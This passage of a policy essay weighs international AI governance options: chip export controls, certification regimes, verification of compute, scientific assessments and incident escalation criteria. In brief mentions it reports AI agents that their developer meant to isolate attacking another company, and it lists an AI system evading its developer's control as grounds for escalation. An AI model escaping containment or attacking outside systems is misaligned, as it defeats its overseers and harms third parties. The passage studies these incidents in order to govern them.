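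However, the controls do not keep all American AI chips out of China. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US*, which favours restrictions, cites reports that smugglers took tens to hundreds of thousands there in 2024. The higher figures are several times the 50,000 chips in the earlier example of a training run at the American reporting threshold, though the smuggled chips are presumably spread among many buyers. ITU describes the supply chain as gradually dividing into two ecosystems, one led by the United States and its allies and the other by China. The controls can also harm countries they do not target, because those countries depend on chips that The Cairo Review's *Silicon Borders* calls "politically gated".

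### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield proposes turning export controls into an international regime modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An International AI Agency, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, would certify each state's regulation of the most advanced AI. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, states without certification could not import advanced chips. The parties would first register every chip under a unique identity, then track who holds each one and carry out random audits. Later they would add security features to the hardware, and finally they would use the agreement to reinforce the agency's monitoring. Access to chips would depend on how a state regulates AI rather than on whether it is an American ally.

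The Oxford report's four factors support this proposal more strongly than its lower rating for chips suggests. The externality is large, because an exported chip can help train a model that causes harm in a third country. Smuggling is a form of arbitrage, since shipments are easiest to divert in the importing states with the weakest customs controls. A registry would work only if countries recorded chips in compatible ways. The lower rating is also in some tension with the high rating for compute-provider oversight, because a government that monitors cloud companies but loses track of chips will miss any data centre that smugglers supply.

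The factors leave out rivalry. A safety rule can benefit both sides, but much of a chip restriction's value to the United States comes from what China loses. If China obtained certification, the agreement would require the United States to let it buy the chips that current policy withholds. Losing access to chips would also be a weak threat against the United States, whose companies design most of them. The lower rating therefore seems right for what the main supplier would gain, but too low for what all states together would gain.

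Belfield concedes that the plan would be "much less motivating" if better algorithms or training spread over many sites made large concentrations of chips less important. Chatham House argues that algorithmic adaptation, smuggling and poor enforcement have already undermined the idea that chips are a permanent chokepoint. This also weakens the case for acting alone. If the supplier's lead in the example were worth 1.5 instead of 3, it would gain only 0.5 by restricting exports, and a treaty would look more attractive. But its threat to cut off access to chips would also be weaker. Belfield expects the new institutions to take years or even decades to build, and the United States may have lost much of its leverage by then.

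## What do the findings imply for international bodies?

A high rating means that states would gain a lot by cooperating on an issue. It doesn't show which organisation should run the cooperation or whether states would join it. Most proposals for international AI governance begin with the organisation rather than the issue.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four possible international institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would assess the science, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for the climate. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would widen access to advanced systems, and an AI Safety Project would give safety researchers computing power and access to models. *Multilateralism in the Global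 Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) reports that Maas and Villalobos (2023) sorted 47 proposals by seven functions: scientific consensus, political consensus and norms, policy coordination, enforcement, emergency response, joint research, and the distribution of benefits.

Neither list matches the nine policy areas exactly. For example, joint research and wider access to AI could be valuable but are mostly outside the areas Dennis and colleagues rated. Four functions are relevant to the ratings. The matches in this table are inferences from what each function involves.

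| Function | High-rated areas it would mainly serve | Lower-rated areas it could also serve |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus | Model evaluations, risk management protocols | Bias mitigation |
| Standards and certification | All five | Data provenance, bias mitigation |
| Verification | Compute-provider oversight, model evaluations | Chip distribution |
| Emergency response | Incident monitoring | None directly |

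### Scientific consensus

Claire Dennis also co-led *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024), a study of how governments could reach a shared view of AI's risks. It concludes that no single process can produce one, because the requirements conflict. Governments accept findings more readily if they helped to write them, but their involvement slows the work. Representatives of 195 governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, and a full assessment typically takes five to seven years. A similar assessment of AI that began when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 would appear between late 2027 and late 2029.

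Pouget and colleagues therefore recommend two reports. The United Nations would produce a broad report every few years on AI's benefits and risks, with governments closely involved. Independent scientists, hosted by another organisation, would write a yearly report on the risks of advanced AI. The paper compares three possible hosts. The network of AI safety institutes has close links to the technology but few members, most of them wealthy countries. The OECD has long experience of annual reports, but China is not a member. The International Science Council, which brings together scientific organisations from around the world, is the most independent of the three but relies on funding for individual projects.

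The yearly report now exists as the *International AI Safety Report*, which has continued into 2026. Pouget and colleagues examined its first, interim version and found that Britain had set the procedures alone and that only a few dozen countries had taken part. That version also relied on published sources, although companies hold much of the latest evidence.

The UN took a different route from the one Pouget and colleagues recommended. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and publish a summary report each year. Pouget and colleagues had warned that a scientist-led UN process might dilute the discussion of risk and lose the political support that comes from involving governments. Losing that support probably matters little for model evaluations, where a few well-equipped institutes can act on technical findings. It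 matters more for risk management, because governments have to decide how much risk to accept and may ignore conclusions they had no part in.

### Standards and certification

The main international forum for AI standards is a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. National delegations have equal votes. Companies can ignore its standards unless a law refers to them. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) describes several weaknesses of this system. The committee works on what its members propose instead of setting its own agenda, it typically revises a standard only every five years, and most of its standards are behind a paywall.

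The paper argues that AI safety institutes should contribute more, because they combine technical staff with the standing of a government body. It compares three groups of countries in which they could do so:

| Group | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration (ten countries, including the US and UK, and the EU) | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for leading models |
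| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| All members of the joint committee | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting how models work |

On this view, different high-rated areas belong in different forums. The paper also cites a list of urgent topics that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology considered ready for standards in 2024. The list includes testing methods, the origins of digital content and incident response, which correspond to areas that Dennis and colleagues rated highly. It also includes transparency about data, although data provenance has a lower rating. The two are compatible because a modest benefit can justify a standard that is easy to agree on.

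A standard does little to prevent regulatory arbitrage if states can ignore it. Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions and leave national regulators to deal with companies. To be certified, a state might have to oversee compute providers by licensing any data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips and forbidding it to serve unlicensed developers. A state without enough specialists could ask the organisation to monitor companies on its behalf.

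Certified states would refuse to import products that contain AI from uncertified states, and could also stop selling chips to those states. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement relies on access to chips, and this plan adds access to customers. Aviation works in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how each state supervises its airlines, and the US aviation regulator can bar a state's airlines from the United States if that state falls short.

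Such a ban also costs the state that imposes it. Suppose that blocking a neighbour's AI products costs a certified state 1, while its own certificate is worth 3 in trade. If enforcement is voluntary, the state may leave it to others to avoid the cost. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of certification. A state that failed to block the products would then save 1 but lose its certificate, which is worth 3.

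If a large market such as the United States or the EU left, the certificate might be worth less than 1, and other members would have reason to stop enforcing. AI imports are also harder to police than aircraft imports, because a customs officer cannot easily tell which model a foreign company used to design a product. The major powers broadly agree on aviation safety, but their interests in AI regulation differ. Trager and colleagues expect some of them to see international monitoring as a chance to learn about rivals' technology.

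### Verification between states

Any strict agreement on compute would need ways to check what states and companies declare. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. These six show the range:

| What a state may want to check | Method | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a large computing site exists | Power use and heat | Usable now, as a rough signal |
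| What happens at a declared site | Visits by inspectors | Usable now |
| Where a chip is | Timing its replies to signals | Near term |
| How much computing a chip has done | A tamper-resistant meter on the chip | Needs research and development |
| Whether a model came from the declared training run | Replaying parts of the training | Needs research and development |
| Whether every party approved a run | Cryptographic keys held by several states | Speculative |

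The location check relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge that only that chip can answer. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes no more than 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Several servers in different places can narrow down the location. The paper cites an estimate that setting up and running such a network might cost less than $1 million over several years.

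Checking what the chip did is much harder. Power use can reveal a large data centre, but a climate simulation may look much like AI training, and the paper found no published figures for false alarms. Nvidia's H100 chips already count their operations, but Nvidia designed the counters to find faults, so they offer little protection against an owner who wants to falsify the total. An inspector could also replay parts of the training. The developer would save copies of the model along the way, and the inspector would repeat short stretches to check whether each copy leads to the next. Researchers have yet to make this secure and efficient enough for a treaty.

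The paper cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If work started in 2026, they would therefore be in wide use between about 2031 and 2034. By then more countries may make advanced chips, which would make it harder to get every manufacturer to include the mechanisms. An agreement signed now would have to rely on inspections, company records and power data. These could reveal a large undeclared site, but would give much weaker evidence of what a developer had trained there.

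### Emergency response

A register of incidents helps regulators learn from past accidents, but during an emergency governments also need to know when to involve each other. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for this decision. An assessor first checks whether AI contributed to the incident and whether it is in scope. Some events then justify immediate escalation, before anyone has confirmed harm, such as expert-level help with a biological or chemical weapon, the theft of a dangerous model, or an AI system evading its developer's control.

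For other incidents, the assessor looks for related cases and judges the severity of the harm. If the harm is still below the threshold, the assessor asks whether it could spread across borders or become irreversible, and whether the incident was a near miss. The result is international escalation, an alert that offers information or help, or no action.

The team tried the criteria on ten real incidents. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. In one of the five, thousands of people separately used the chatbot Grok to make nonconsensual sexual images, at a peak of about 6,700 images an hour. Assessing each image alone could have missed the scale of the problem. An alleged plot to use the poison ricin led to no action because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved.

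Gomez and colleagues argue that parts of the EU's AI Act and California's frontier AI law require confirmed harm, so some dangers would be detected too late. For instance, a developer can discover that someone has stolen its model but cannot see what the thief does with it. Some legal thresholds are also hard to apply quickly. An official may need weeks to decide whether an incident infringed fundamental rights, so the team recommends agreeing in advance on measurable substitutes.

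The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 would arguably have met the criteria for immediate escalation, since agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate attacked another company. But the criteria work only if someone reports the event. Because developers usually see the warning signs first, the team favours mandatory reporting, though it leaves open which institution should receive the reports. The team also tested the criteria on only ten incidents, and it acknowledges that other assessors might have classified some of them differently.

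### One body or several?

States could give all these functions to one organisation or divide them among several. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) examine this choice in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* A central body could link issues, for example by suspending the certificate of a state that hid serious incidents. States would also find it harder to take a dispute to whichever forum suited them. A small foreign ministry with two AI specialists can follow one organisation much more easily than six. Natorski notes that many AI collaborations already exist, but only a few states take part continuously in the most important ones.

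A central body could be slow, and a dispute over chips might delay uncontroversial work on watermarks. Ho and colleagues think small groups of leading or like-minded states may have to address urgent risks first, though these groups could find it harder to recruit other countries later.

The ratings fit a few specialised bodies better than a single one. Overseeing compute providers requires inspectors and penalties, whereas a common format for content provenance needs many users but no inspectors. Evaluations, incident reports and risk management should be more closely linked because they draw on much the same experts and evidence. For example, an evaluator who finds a dangerous ability needs to know whether it has already caused an accident. Separate bodies could still share staff or attend each other's meetings, as Pouget and colleagues suggest for the two scientific reports.

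### Would states agree?

All of this assumes that states are willing to cooperate where they would benefit. *Global AI governance* (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024) examines the barriers to cooperation and possible ways forward. One obvious barrier is rivalry, which Chatham House sees as the motive behind American chip controls. Another is that intergovernmental bodies have become increasingly gridlocked, as Pouget and colleagues observe. Negotiating over a highly rated issue could therefore still be a poor use of diplomats' time.

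Diplomats' time is scarce, so they need some way to choose between issues. Dennis and colleagues offer their results as a guide to priorities and do not promise that agreement will follow. That is reasonable, but negotiators also need to know how likely an agreement is. Suppose that an agreement on compute providers would have a benefit of 10 and a 10 per cent chance of success, while a common format for incident reports would have a benefit of 4 and a 50 per cent chance. If both take the same effort, the expected benefit is 1 for compute and 2 for incident reports. The ratings help to rule out issues with little to gain, but negotiators who rely on them alone could choose the wrong issue from the remaining five.

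Recent diplomacy gives some idea of where agreement is easier. The last column of this table compares the main points of four initiatives with the five high-rated areas.

| Initiative | Main points | High-rated areas covered |
|---|---|---|
| World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in July 2025 | Coordination of AI development and governance, with support for developing countries | None specifically |
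| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents | Model evaluations, incident monitoring |
| UN Secretary-General's call, 23 November 2026 | A global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight | Risk management protocols |
| Manchester Compact, which Britain plans to seek in 2027 | Human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, beneficial use | Incident monitoring, risk management protocols and probably model evaluations |

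Only one of the three initiatives of November 2026, the Paris Call, has signatories so far. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed it, The Next Web reported, but it sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China, which produce most of the leading models, did not sign. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed but Google and Meta did not, so the promises cover some leading developers whose government did not sign.

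This partly supports the objection. Governments and companies accepted testing and incident alerts in a form that demands little of them, and none of the four initiatives has oversight of compute providers among its main points. The United States adopted a rule on remote access to compute that November, but it acted alone and aimed the rule largely at China. Rivalry doesn't explain why content provenance is also missing, since common formats would benefit almost everyone and threaten nobody's lead. Perhaps heads of government leave it to technical bodies, or find it less urgent than agents that break into other companies.

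The other two initiatives of that month are still plans. Al Jazeera reported that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked countries to develop the framework, but he cannot make them adopt it. Britain intends to use its G20 presidency to pursue the Manchester Compact, according to the Prime Minister's Office. That will test the objection more directly than the Paris Call did, because the United States and China both belong to the G20. If both accepted even a modest duty to disclose incidents, that would go further than anything in the Paris Call.
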